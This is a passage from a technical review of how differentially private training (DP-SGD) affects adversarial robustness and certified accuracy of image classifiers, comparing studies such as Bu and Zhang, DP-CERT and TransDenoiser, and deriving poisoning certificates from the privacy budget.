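Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their strongest results, on CIFAR-10, use a model that Tramèr and Boneh had studied, in which DP-SGD trains only a linear classifier on top of SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. At a privacy budget of 2, they varied the learning rate and scaled every example's gradient to length 1, which removed the clipping norm as a hyperparameter. They attacked the models using PGD with 20 steps and a maximum L-infinity perturbation of 2/255 (about 0.008).

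| Learning rate | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.4% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy under attack | 75.5% | 81.0% | 78.9% | 58.3% | 27.0% |

Every model in the table has the same privacy guarantee. A developer who tuned only for clean accuracy would choose a learning rate of 0.5, which gives three points more clean accuracy than the most robust model but 54 points less accuracy under attack. The best non-private model in the sweep had 94.3% clean accuracy and 79.6% accuracy under attack. The most robust private model was slightly more accurate under attack and about five points less accurate on clean inputs.

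The private model's advantage grows with the size of the attack. At 4/255, the private model tuned for robustness had 68.9% accuracy and its ordinary counterpart 53.6%. This comparison somewhat favors the private model, because Bu and Zhang tuned both for attacks of size 2/255, and an ordinary model tuned for larger attacks might have done better. When they trained both on adversarial examples, the ordinary model was more accurate, at 83.1% against 75.6%.

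The paper recommends small clipping norms and large learning rates, but its figures support small learning rates for robustness. For the robust model at a privacy budget of 2, an appendix gives both a learning rate of 4 with clipping norm $C = 0.0625$ and a learning rate of 0.0625 with $C = 0.25$. The second setting must be correct, because the product of its learning rate and $C$ is 0.016, the most robust learning rate in the table.

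Bu and Zhang also trained whole networks, with mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, 54% of correctly classified images were still classified correctly after an L2 attack of size 0.5 on a private network with a privacy budget of 2, against 28% for the ordinary network. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, they updated all layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. After a PGD attack in L2, 59% of correctly classified images were still classified correctly by the private network and 73% by the ordinary one. An L-infinity attack of size 2/255 reduced both networks to about 1% accuracy.

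### How the settings account for the disagreement

The next table shows these results on the same scale. Its last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that the model still classified correctly after the attack. The CIFAR-10 rows are for the linear classifier.

| Study and dataset | Private settings | Attack | Ordinary | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues, MNIST | $C = 1$, $\eta = 0.05$ | PGD, 40 steps, L-infinity 0.1 | 81% | 63% |
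| Boenisch and colleagues, MNIST, custom | $C = 1$, $\eta = 0.05$ | Boundary, L2 1.0 | 81% | 78% |
| Boenisch and colleagues, MNIST, custom | $C = 10$, $\eta = 0.05$ | Boundary, L2 1.0 | 81% | 13% |
| Bu and Zhang, MNIST | $C = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$ | PGD, 20 steps, L2 1.0 | 67% | 65% |
| Bu and Zhang, Fashion-MNIST | $C = 0.1$, $\eta = 4$ | PGD, 20 steps, L2 0.5 | 28% | 54% |
| Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10, tuned for accuracy | $C = 0.1$, $\eta = 4$ | PGD, 20 steps, L-infinity 4/255 | 17% | 0.2% |
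| Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10, tuned for robustness | $C = 0.25$, $\eta = 0.0625$ | PGD, 20 steps, L-infinity 4/255 | 57% | 77% |

Two pairs of rows differ only in settings. In both, the private model is much more fragile when the product of learning rate and clipping norm, which scales each update and its noise, is larger. For the custom MNIST network, the product is 0.05 in the robust case and 0.5 in the fragile one. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it is 0.016 and 0.4.

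The product can't explain every result, since the private Fashion-MNIST network has a product of 0.4 and still beats the ordinary network, which was very fragile. The CIFAR-10 results also depend on the baseline, because 17% of images survived in one ordinary classifier and 57% in another that differed only in its learning rate. Whether private training appears to help or harm therefore depends on how carefully the researchers tuned both models.

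The studies also used attacks of different strength, and only Boenisch and colleagues included one that needs no gradients. The low survival rates in the table are reliable because each successful attack produced an actual adversarial example, but a better attack might lower the high ones. Gradient masking seems unlikely in the CIFAR-10 classifiers, because the private and ordinary versions share all the pretrained layers and differ only in the last one, and because stronger gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same accuracies.

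### How clipping can help

Bu and Zhang offer a theoretical example in which clipping moves a classifier towards greater robustness. An input consists of $d$ numbers. In the negative class each number has mean $-\theta$ and standard deviation $s$, and in the positive class it has mean $\theta$ and the larger standard deviation $Ks$. The classifier adds up the numbers, adds an intercept $b$, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Its error under L-infinity attacks of size $\gamma$ is

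$$\frac{1}{2}\Phi\left(\frac{b - d(\theta - \gamma)}{\sqrt{d}\,s}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\Phi\left(\frac{-b - d(\theta - \gamma)}{K\sqrt{d}\,s}\right).$$

For $d = 2$, $\theta = 1$, $s = 0.2$ and $K = 4$, the best intercept on unaltered inputs is 1.09, which puts the decision boundary farther from the mean of the widely spread positive class. An attack moves both classes towards each other by the same distance. That distance is more standard deviations for the narrow class, so the best intercept is lower under attack, at 0.70 for attacks of size 0.3. Using this intercept instead of 1.09 cuts the error under attack from 7.7% to 1.9% but raises the clean error from 0.2% to 0.4%.

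Ordinary training moves the intercept towards 1.09 because the positive class has more examples that are badly misclassified, and these have large gradients. With a small clipping norm, all examples have equal influence on the intercept, so it settles at a lower value. Bu and Zhang prove that any intercept below the clean optimum is the best one for some attack size. In their simulation, at a privacy budget of 15, DP-SGD reached roughly the best intercept for attacks of size 0.075.

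This example helps explain why a private linear classifier can beat an ordinary one, but it is narrow. It has one trained parameter, and the benefit requires one class to be more spread out than the other. The benefit also comes entirely from clipping, since the analysis leaves out the noise, which doesn't shift the intercept on average.

### How noise can harm

*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) derives bounds on how fast training converges when DP-SGD is run on adversarial examples. Adversarial training adds a term that depends on the size of the attack, and private training adds one that depends on the noise and the dimension. When the two methods are combined, these terms add almost independently, so neither method makes the other's term much larger. The paper does not claim that its bounds are tight. Because they concern the speed of training, they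 also don't show whether gradient noise alone makes a network sensitive to small input changes.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* addresses that question for a simple model. Each image has two patches. One contains a fixed pattern $u$, called a feature, which depends on the class and is common or rare within it. The other contains random noise. The network has one layer of neurons that output zero for negative inputs, with $m$ neurons for each of the two classes. Let $\tau = \rho C/B$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. The feature-to-noise ratio is then

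$$F = \frac{\|u\|_2}{\tau}.$$

The paper's upper bound on the ordinary test loss has three parts: one that vanishes as training continues, one that shrinks as the training set grows, and one proportional to $1/F$ that remains. The third part is larger for features that are rare in the training data and when clipping is severe. A matching lower bound, which also shrinks as $F$ grows, shows that some harm from noise is unavoidable in this model.

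For attacks of size $a$ in the $L_p$ norm, the theorem states that, with high probability, the loss under attack is at most the ordinary bound plus a term of order

$$\left(\frac{TC}{m} + \frac{\sqrt{Td}\,\tau}{m} + \sqrt{d}\,s_0\right) a\, d^{\,1 - 1/p},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $d$ the number of values in a patch, and $s_0$ the standard deviation of the initial weights. The reasoning is that a change $a$ to a patch shifts a neuron's input by the product of its weights with that change. Longer weight vectors therefore allow a larger shift, and noise makes the weights longer. If a developer adds steps at a fixed privacy budget, $\tau$ has to grow with $\sqrt{T}$, so the noise term then grows in proportion to $T$.

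The theorem requires a small learning rate and batches that each contain at least a fixed fraction of the training set. The gradient noise must be smaller than the noise in the patches, which must be smaller than the features. The paper also assumes that the loss on every test example stays above some positive constant. It calls this assumption mild because noisy training rarely produces a perfect model.

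The theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss under attack, so it shows that noise can raise the bound, but not that it raises the loss itself. The noise term also looks small. For the MNIST settings of Boenisch and colleagues, with $\rho = 1.3$ and $d = 784$, it is about a thousandth of the first term, ignoring the constants that the theorem leaves out. However, both terms grow in proportion to $C$ at a fixed privacy budget, which agrees with the direction of their results.

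The experiments support the theory only in part. On synthetic data with 450 training examples, the ordinary loss generally rose with the noise, and the loss under PGD attack rose for some classes and groups. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used networks trained at a privacy budget of 3 and lowered the feature-to-noise ratio by padding the images with background and shrinking them back to size. Without padding, the MNIST network was 97% accurate on clean images and 95% accurate under PGD attacks of size 4/255. With 75% padding, its accuracy fell to 86% on clean images and 1% under attack. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images fell from 58% to 46%, and its accuracy under attack was only 3% even without padding.

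The private networks were not compared with a non-private one, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to privacy. A smaller digit is easier to alter with the same pixel changes, whatever the training method. The same limitation applies to an experiment that reduced the training examples for the digit 5 from 3,000 to 100. Accuracy on that digit fell from 97% to 71%, and accuracy under attack fell from 97% to 60%.

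### Pretraining and high dimensions

Pretraining on public data should reduce these harms, since a network that starts with good features needs fewer noisy steps. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* shows that this depends on how closely the public data resemble the private data. In its model, the bound on the loss after private fine-tuning rises with the angle between the public and private features, and beyond some angle pretraining can be worse than starting from scratch. To test this, the paper pretrained networks on upright images and fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones:

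| Rotation of the private images | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

The larger network gained the most clean accuracy from matching pretraining data and lost the most from mismatched data. Clean accuracy limits the certified accuracy such a network could reach but doesn't measure its sensitivity to small input changes. A hospital that started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs would face a similar mismatch, which rotation imitates only crudely.

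*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), which also studies two-layer convolutional networks, suggests by contrast that privacy noise can improve performance on new data when the dimension is high. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* describes its own result as complementary because it applies to moderate dimensions. The two papers also measure different things, and better performance on unaltered images does not imply resistance to altered ones. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) finds that private training needs a stronger signal relative to the noise in the data than ordinary training does, especially at small privacy budgets.

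A connection between privacy and fragile features also appears without DP-SGD. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, examined defences against attacks that reconstruct training images of faces. Three of the defences, meant to make a model depend less on its training images, did not do so by a standard measure. The models leaked less almost exactly in proportion to their increased vulnerability to adversarial examples, and the paper attributes the protection to a shift towards features that help with classification but are easily disrupted. These defences give no differential privacy guarantee, so the result can't be applied to a particular epsilon.

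### From attacks to certificates

Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. For the CIFAR-10 model that Bu and Zhang tuned for accuracy at a privacy budget of 2, no valid method could therefore certify more than 0.16% of images against input changes of size 4/255. For the model they tuned for robustness, the limit is 68.9%.

These limits don't carry over to randomized smoothing, which certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not the network that the attackers tested. PGD will find a thin region of wrong predictions next to an image if the network has one, but the vote hardly changes if few noisy copies fall into that region. The norm matters too, because an L2 certificate would need a radius of 0.87 to cover every L-infinity change of size 4/255 to a CIFAR-10 image.

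The most relevant measurement for smoothing is how often a private network classifies noisy copies correctly. Tursynbek and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on MNIST-C, which applies 31 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, to the test images. On images with Gaussian noise, the ordinary network was 94.5% accurate and the private one 81.2%. This gap of 13.3 points compares with 2.6 on clean images. (The paper prints 88.05% for the ordinary network, but its stated gap and its average over all corruptions are consistent only with 94.5%.) Three other kinds of random noise produced gaps of only 2.8 to 5.9 points, while changes in brightness produced a gap of 69 points.

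Both networks had seen only clean images in training, whereas a developer who plans to use smoothing would train on noisy ones.

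## Private training on noisy or attacked copies of each image

Randomized smoothing requires a network to classify heavily noised images, which a network trained only on clean images does badly. In non-private training, the developer can fix this by adding noise of the same strength to the training images. This is more complicated with DP-SGD, because each extra version of an image gives that image another way to influence the model.

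### When extra copies cost privacy

If a developer makes two noisy copies of every scan and clips the gradients of all three versions separately whenever the scan enters the batch, removing one patient can shift the sum by up to $3C$. Each clipped gradient can have length $C$, and all three may point the same way. The gradient noise would have to triple to keep the old guarantee. Without that increase, the effective noise multiplier falls to a third of its stated value. In the earlier MNIST example with 2,000 steps and $\rho = 2$, the quick estimate of epsilon would rise from 0.9 to about 6, and a proven bound would be higher still. *DP-Mix* (2023), a paper on data augmentation for private training, gives the same warning about making several copies of each example before training starts.

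A developer could instead replace each scan with one freshly altered version at every step. That leaves one gradient per patient and uses no extra privacy budget. But De and colleagues found that this lowered both training and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. They think the random alterations make the gradients more variable, so training needs more steps than the privacy budget allows.

### Averaging before clipping

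Their solution, augmentation multiplicity, computes the gradients of all the copies of an image, averages them, and clips the average. Each patient then contributes one gradient of length at most $C$, however many copies there are, so the calculation of epsilon stays the same. In their tests with a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, accuracy rose steadily as the number of copies went from 2 to 32. The averaging removes some of the randomness that the alterations introduce, but it doesn't reduce the noise that DP-SGD adds.

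Altered copies may also help more examples contribute to each training step. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022) found that, without augmentation, more and more of the training examples' gradients shrank to nearly zero as training went on. An example with a near-zero gradient adds almost nothing to the sum, but the noise added in that step stays the same size. With strong augmentation, the gradients' lengths stayed closer together throughout training.

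The method works only if all the versions come from one record. Mixup, which blends two or more images into one, breaks this condition because removing one patient would also change the blends made with other patients' scans. Microbatching, an older shortcut, clips the average gradient of several different examples. Adding a patient to such a group can reverse the direction of its clipped average while the length stays at $C$, so *DP-Mix* puts the possible shift at $2C$. Copies of a single scan enter and leave the batch together, which limits the shift to $C$.

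An audit can check such an argument. The auditor attacks a training procedure and uses the attack's success rate to calculate a lower bound on epsilon. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) audited CIFAR-10 networks trained with different numbers of copies per image and found no clear trend in the leakage.

### DP-CERT, step by step

Wu and colleagues applied this idea to certificates. Their framework, DP-CERT, replaces the crops and flips of De and colleagues with the noise that randomized smoothing will use later. One training step goes as follows:

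1. Sample a batch, with each image entering independently.
2. For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, make $K$ altered copies $x_i^1, \dots, x_i^K$. In the simplest version, each is the image plus fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Keep the original as $x_i^0$.
3. Average the gradients of all $K + 1$ versions.
4. Clip the average to length $C$, add up the results over the batch, add the gradient noise, and update the parameters.

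In the notation used so far, with $\text{clip}_C$ for the clipping step, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \text{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K} \nabla L(w;\, x_i^j, y_i)\right) + \rho C\, \xi\right).$$

After training, the developer certifies new images by randomized smoothing with the same $\sigma$. A standard privacy accountant covers the whole procedure. The noise on the images might add some privacy protection, but Wu and colleagues don't claim any. Counting it would require clipping the images first, and the batch includes the clean original anyway.

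They tested four variants. DP-Gaussian is the procedure above. The others add a technique from certified training without privacy:

- DP-SmoothAdv uses attacked copies. For each image it searches, within a set L2 distance, for the altered image on which the network's average score for the correct class under noise is lowest, and trains on that.
- DP-Stability adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the network's scores for the original and for each noisy copy.
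- DP-MACER adds a penalty for short certified radii.

The MACER penalty applies to images that the smoothed classifier gets right. With $s_y$ as the average score of the correct class over the noisy copies, $s_{\text{next}}$ as the highest average score of any other class, and $\gamma$ as a chosen threshold, it is

$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma - \left(\Phi^{-1}(s_y) - \Phi^{-1}(s_{\text{next}})\right)\right\}.$$

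The difference in the inner brackets is the smoothing formula's radius without its factor of $\sigma/2$, computed from scores instead of votes. Each of these penalties depends only on one image and its copies, so it enters that image's gradient before clipping and uses no extra privacy budget. Attacked copies use no extra budget either, because the search for them uses only the image and the current weights, which are already the output of private steps.

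### Results at a privacy budget of 3

Every private model in the main comparison has $\epsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network from scratch with two noisy copies per image. For CIFAR-10, they took CrossViT-Tiny, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it for ten more epochs with one noisy copy per image. The baselines were ordinary training, plain DP-SGD, and PSAC, a variant of DP-SGD whose clipping rule introduces less bias. They certified robustness using 10,000 noisy copies per image at 99.9% confidence.

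The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at an L2 size of 0.25, for $\sigma = 0.25$:

| Training method | MNIST clean | MNIST certified | Fashion-MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no privacy | 99.1% | 83.6% | 89.3% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.1% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 53.2% | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| PSAC | 98.3% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 49.0% | 89.8% | 2.8% |
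| DP-Gaussian | 98.1% | 95.7% | 84.8% | 75.8% | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 98.1% | 96.0% | 84.0% | 75.9% | 87.9% | 44.3% |
| DP-Stability | 97.9% | 95.9% | 84.2% | 75.7% | 88.5% | 41.6% |
| DP-MACER | 98.1% | 95.6% | 84.8% | 75.8% | 87.5% | 41.7% |

The clean accuracies are for the network alone, without the vote over noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with plain DP-SGD classifies nine in ten clean images correctly, but almost none of those predictions can be certified. Training on one noisy copy per image raises certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points.

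Ordinary training scores 9.5% on CIFAR-10, nearly as bad as DP-SGD. A network that put every noisy image into the same class would score 10%, so both networks have failed, and the six-point gap between them is little evidence about the effect of privacy. On the easier datasets, where networks trained without noisy images still work to some extent, private training sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. At $\sigma = 0.5$, plain DP-SGD certifies more MNIST images than ordinary training (50.0% against 31.8%) but fewer Fashion-MNIST images (29.8% against 34.9%).

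The next table shows the effect of the smoothing noise. The average certified radius in the last column counts misclassified images as zero.

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Ordinary, certified at 0.25 | DP-SGD, certified at 0.25 | DP-Gaussian, certified at 0.25 | DP-Gaussian, average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 83.6% | 88.3% | 95.7% | 0.74 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 31.8% | 50.0% | 94.7% | 1.25 |
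| MNIST | 1.0 | 10.7% | 10.4% | 85.6% | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 41.8% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 9.7% | 9.8% | 35.5% | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 9.7% | 5.9% | 25.4% | 0.30 |

At $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius that the procedure can certify with 10,000 copies is 0.80, and the average on MNIST is already 0.74. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the most common MNIST radius for DP-Gaussian is about 1.6, which is also the maximum. The MNIST tests therefore can't distinguish well between good methods, and using more copies at certification time would probably increase many of the radii.

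The more elaborate variants improve little on DP-Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv is 2.5 points ahead of it at $\sigma = 0.25$ but about four points behind at the two larger noise levels, and its attacks make training much slower. MACER nearly matches DP-Gaussian at the two smaller noise levels, perhaps because its penalty depends on average scores, which one or two noisy copies estimate very roughly. Wu and colleagues recommend plain Gaussian copies for training from scratch, and the stability penalty for fine-tuning a pretrained network because it keeps the most clean accuracy.

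The number of copies makes little difference either. On Fashion-MNIST with $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy stayed about the same whether the network trained on eight noisy copies per image or on a single noisy copy in place of the original, which is plain DP-SGD on noisy images and doesn't need augmentation multiplicity. The gain in certified accuracy therefore comes from training on noise, and averaging over many copies, which raised clean accuracy by seven points for De and colleagues, adds little to it.

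### What the comparison does not isolate

None of these models was trained on noisy copies without privacy. The gap between 9.5% and 41.8% on CIFAR-10 measures the value of training on noise, not a benefit of privacy. Measuring how much privacy lowers accuracy would require training the same CrossViT-Tiny on noisy images with ordinary SGD. The closest substitute is the non-private networks of Cohen and colleagues, which at $\sigma = 0.5$ had a certified accuracy of 55% at size 0.25, about 20 points above DP-Gaussian. But those networks had a different design and were trained from scratch for much longer, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to privacy.

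The experiments also fix epsilon at 3. No published study appears to train on noisy copies at several values of epsilon and report certified accuracy at each, so it is unclear how the privacy budget affects certified accuracy for the method that works best. Pretraining makes the answer harder to guess. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, De and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 and 96.7% at an epsilon of 8, while their networks trained from scratch gained about 25 points over the same range. If certified accuracy behaves similarly, a smaller epsilon might hardly change DP-CERT's CIFAR-10 results but could greatly reduce the certified accuracy of a private model trained from scratch.

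Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate and clipping norm by clean accuracy. Bu and Zhang had shown for a similar pretrained setting that the best learning rate for clean accuracy can perform very badly under attack, so other settings might certify more images. The published tuning results can't be used to check this because they list only clean accuracy. With DP-Gaussian on CIFAR-10, a clipping norm of 0.1 gave 87.6% clean accuracy, while norms of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 all gave about 84%. A smooth tuning curve would not normally have one isolated peak, so these results suggest a good deal of variation between runs. The main results have no error bars, and differences of two or three points between the CIFAR-10 variants may be due to chance.

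### Slope and curvature around each image

To find out why some models certify more images than others, Wu and colleagues measured three properties of the network around each test image. For a small change $a$ to an image $x$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x + a) \approx L(x) + g^\top a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^\top H a,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The length of $g$ is the steepest slope at the image. The spectral norm of $H$ is the sharpest curvature there. If both are small, no small change to the image can raise the loss by much.

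Slope and curvature describe only the immediate surroundings of the image, and certified radii often reach further. The third measure, the local Lipschitz constant, looks at a whole neighbourhood. It is

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \zeta} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_\infty},$$

where $f$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer and $\zeta$ the size of the neighbourhood. It gives the largest change in the layer's output per unit of change in the image. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly, so Wu and colleagues searched for it with a PGD-style attack, and the true value may be higher.

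On MNIST, ordinary training gave slopes that clustered around one fairly high value. Plain DP-SGD gave two clusters, with small slopes for most images and very large slopes for some, which are the likely targets for an attacker. Wu and colleagues attribute the second cluster to clipping, which cuts the influence of unusual images because they have large gradients in training, so the network never learns them. These extreme images would also help explain why Tursynbek and colleagues found much sharper curvature in private networks, even though most images may look well protected. Training on Gaussian copies moved the whole distribution towards smaller values and reduced the number of extreme images.

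When Wu and colleagues grouped test images by certified radius, the logarithm of each measure fell steadily as the radius grew. Of the three measures, the Lipschitz constant was most closely related to the radius in private models. Slope alone can be misleading. For example, at equal certified radii, DP-Stability networks had much larger slopes than the other variants but lower Lipschitz constants. They also had the highest accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack.

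These are correlations within a few trained models, and they are partly expected because a network that gives a consistent answer throughout a neighbourhood tends to have both a small Lipschitz constant and a long radius. A developer could still use the measure to find patients whose scans a private model handles badly, since those patients are likely to be in the second cluster.

### TransDenoiser: counting the image noise towards privacy

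DP-CERT adds noise to the images and separate noise to the gradients, but only the gradient noise counts towards epsilon. In the doctoral thesis *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Pengfei Tang tries to make the image noise count as well. (Wu and colleagues cite this work through a 2022 preprint by Tang and co-workers, which is unrelated to the earlier study on pretraining with synthetic images.) Tang's system, TransDenoiser, puts a denoiser in front of an already trained classifier and trains only the denoiser, which learns to reconstruct a clean image from a noisy one.

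The argument starts from the same kind of approximation as above. If $b$ is the noise on an image, the gradient of the denoiser's loss shifts by about $Ab$, where the matrix $A$ describes how each pixel affects each parameter's gradient. The image noise thus turns into gradient noise, though of unequal strength in different directions. Tang takes the weakest direction, measured by the smallest singular value $s$ of $AA^\top$, and credits every step with gradient noise of variance $T s \sigma^2$ over $T$ steps. The training procedure adds only the noise still missing from the required total $\xi$,

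$$\bar\sigma^2 = \xi^2 - T s \sigma^2,$$

or none if the credit is already large enough.

In the experiments, at a privacy budget of 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, TransDenoiser had about the same certified accuracy as a non-private version. A third version, which added the full gradient noise without counting the image noise toward the privacy guarantee, did considerably worse. Tang reads this as evidence that the method saves a large part of the privacy budget.

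The proof doesn't support that reading. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise on one image can move the gradient in at most 3,072 directions. A denoiser with more parameters than that has directions the noise doesn't reach, where $s$ is zero. Noise on the other images in the batch may cover some of these directions, but nothing guarantees it. The thesis splits the parameters into several groups to make the matrices smaller, but each group is then a separate release of private information, and the privacy losses add up.

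The factor $T$ is also doubtful. The thesis justifies it on the grounds that the procedure adds the image noise once, at the start of training, but the printed algorithm draws fresh noise at every step, which gives no reason to multiply the credit by $T$. If the noise were drawn only once, all the steps would share it, and each would still use the clean image, because the loss compares the denoiser's output with that image. The amount of extra noise also depends on the private images. Tang answers that attackers can't see it, but a proof of differential privacy has to cover its effect on the trained model even if no one sees the amount.

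If the credit is too generous, the gradient noise is too small, and we would expect the result to match a model trained without privacy. The version with full gradient noise has the more defensible guarantee, so its lower curve is a better guide to what such a system can do. Even that guarantee covers only the denoiser, because Tang treats the classifiers that label its output as public. The CIFAR-10 classifier, built on VGG16, classifies 86% of test images correctly, so it must have been trained on labelled images of the same ten classes. If those images came from the CIFAR-10 training set, the complete system doesn't protect that set.

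The thesis varies epsilon from 0.25 to 2, and accuracy rises with epsilon for every system tested. But this is accuracy under L2 attacks of size 2.0, not certified accuracy. Tang also reran Secure-SGD after correcting an error in its published code, which used a variance where it needed a standard deviation.

### The reported 2.5-fold gain

Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that DP-CERT raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 2.5 times over TransDenoiser, the leading earlier system, at the same privacy guarantee. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, for several reasons.

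Wu and colleagues could not run TransDenoiser, Secure-SGD and StoBatch because the code was incompatible with theirs, so they copied the results from the 2022 preprint. They note that the preprint gave "limited experimental settings" to match. The thesis version of those experiments uses an epsilon of 1. Wu and colleagues write that all their private models have an epsilon of 3, but also that they replicated the earlier setting for this comparison, without stating its epsilon. If the copied curves come from the thesis experiments and DP-CERT ran at 3, DP-CERT had a weaker privacy guarantee, and the comparison favours it.

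The size of the gain is uncertain too. The abstract reports a 2.5-fold increase, while the main text describes the best variant as "over 250% better" at an L2 radius of 0.7, which would be a 3.5-fold increase. Both ratios are for a large radius, where certified accuracies are low and a difference of a few percentage points produces a large ratio. The underlying networks also differ. CrossViT-Tiny is smaller than VGG16 but more accurate, at almost 90% on clean images even after private training.

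Other differences favour TransDenoiser, which probably trained with less real privacy than stated and used a classifier that it treated as public. So DP-CERT may well be better by a wide margin, and it is certainly simpler and faster because it runs no denoiser. But the factor of 2.5 was not measured under equal conditions. DP-CERT's own comparison of private networks trained with and without noisy copies is much more reliable.

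### Adversarial training with DP-SGD

Adversarial training replaces or supplements each training image with an attacked version of it. It aims to improve accuracy under attack but does not by itself certify robustness. Without privacy protection, it can make a model leak more about its training data. Cresswell cites a study by Song and colleagues in which six common defences against adversarial examples all made it easier to tell whether an image had been in the training set. Under DP-SGD the privacy guarantee still holds, because clipping limits the combined effect of an image and its attacked version on each update.

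In a 2022 preprint, *Practical adversarial training with differential privacy for deep learning*, Bu, Li and Zhao proposed combining adversarial training directly with DP-SGD. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method replaces each original image with one attacked by FGSM or PGD, then clips gradients and adds noise as usual. There is still one gradient per image, so the privacy calculation is the same as for plain DP-SGD. However, training takes longer. A ten-step PGD attack needs ten gradient calculations for every image in every batch, in addition to the per-example gradients that already make DP-SGD slow.

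Bu and Zhang conclude from their theoretical analysis that a private classifier trained without attacked images may be the most robust.

No system published up to late 2026 has replaced DP-CERT. Cresswell, who co-wrote the DP-CERT paper, published a position paper in 2025 that lists conflicts between privacy and robustness but reports no new certified accuracies. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* analyses private networks under attack without training them on noisy copies. Theoretical work has not yet addressed whether noisy copies would shrink the noise term in its bound.

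## Certificates against altered training data, where a smaller budget helps

A poisoning certificate, which covers changes to the training set, follows directly from the privacy budget, while the certified radius around a test image depends on the budget only indirectly. A hospital that pools scans from many clinics could use a poisoning certificate to show that a few mislabelled or malicious scans would not have changed a diagnosis.

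### The bound and its best budget

Let $p_1$ be the probability, over the randomness of training, that a newly trained model assigns a given image to its most likely class, and $p_2$ the probability for the runner-up. The certificate applies to the most likely class, so it covers a vote over many training runs, not a single model's prediction.

Suppose $\delta = 0$. By group privacy, adding or removing $R$ training examples can lower $p_1$ by at most a factor of $e^{R\varepsilon}$ and raise $p_2$ by at most the same factor. The prediction therefore survives if $e^{-R\varepsilon} p_1 > e^{R\varepsilon} p_2$, which is the same as

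$$R < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

| $\varepsilon$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Bound on $R$ | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.99 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.44 | 1 |

A tenth of the budget certifies ten times as many changes if the probabilities stay the same. But a smaller budget requires more noise in training, and if that noise lowers the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the whole gain disappears. With a very large budget the bound falls below 1, and with a very small one the models learn so little that they hardly favour any class. The budget that certifies the most changes lies somewhere in between.

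The same inequality also limits how far the combined probability of all the other classes can rise, and the top class wins as long as that total stays below one half. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and a budget of 0.1, this argument certifies 16 changes instead of 10 for the same training procedure.

A positive $\delta$ weakens the bound. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives the general version, which amounts to adding $\delta/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$ to both probabilities before taking the logarithm. This hardly changes the bound for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But if every training run gives the same answer, the original bound is infinite, while a $\delta$ of 0.00001 limits it to 46 changes at a budget of 0.1 and 6 at a budget of 1.

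### Attack costs and predictions

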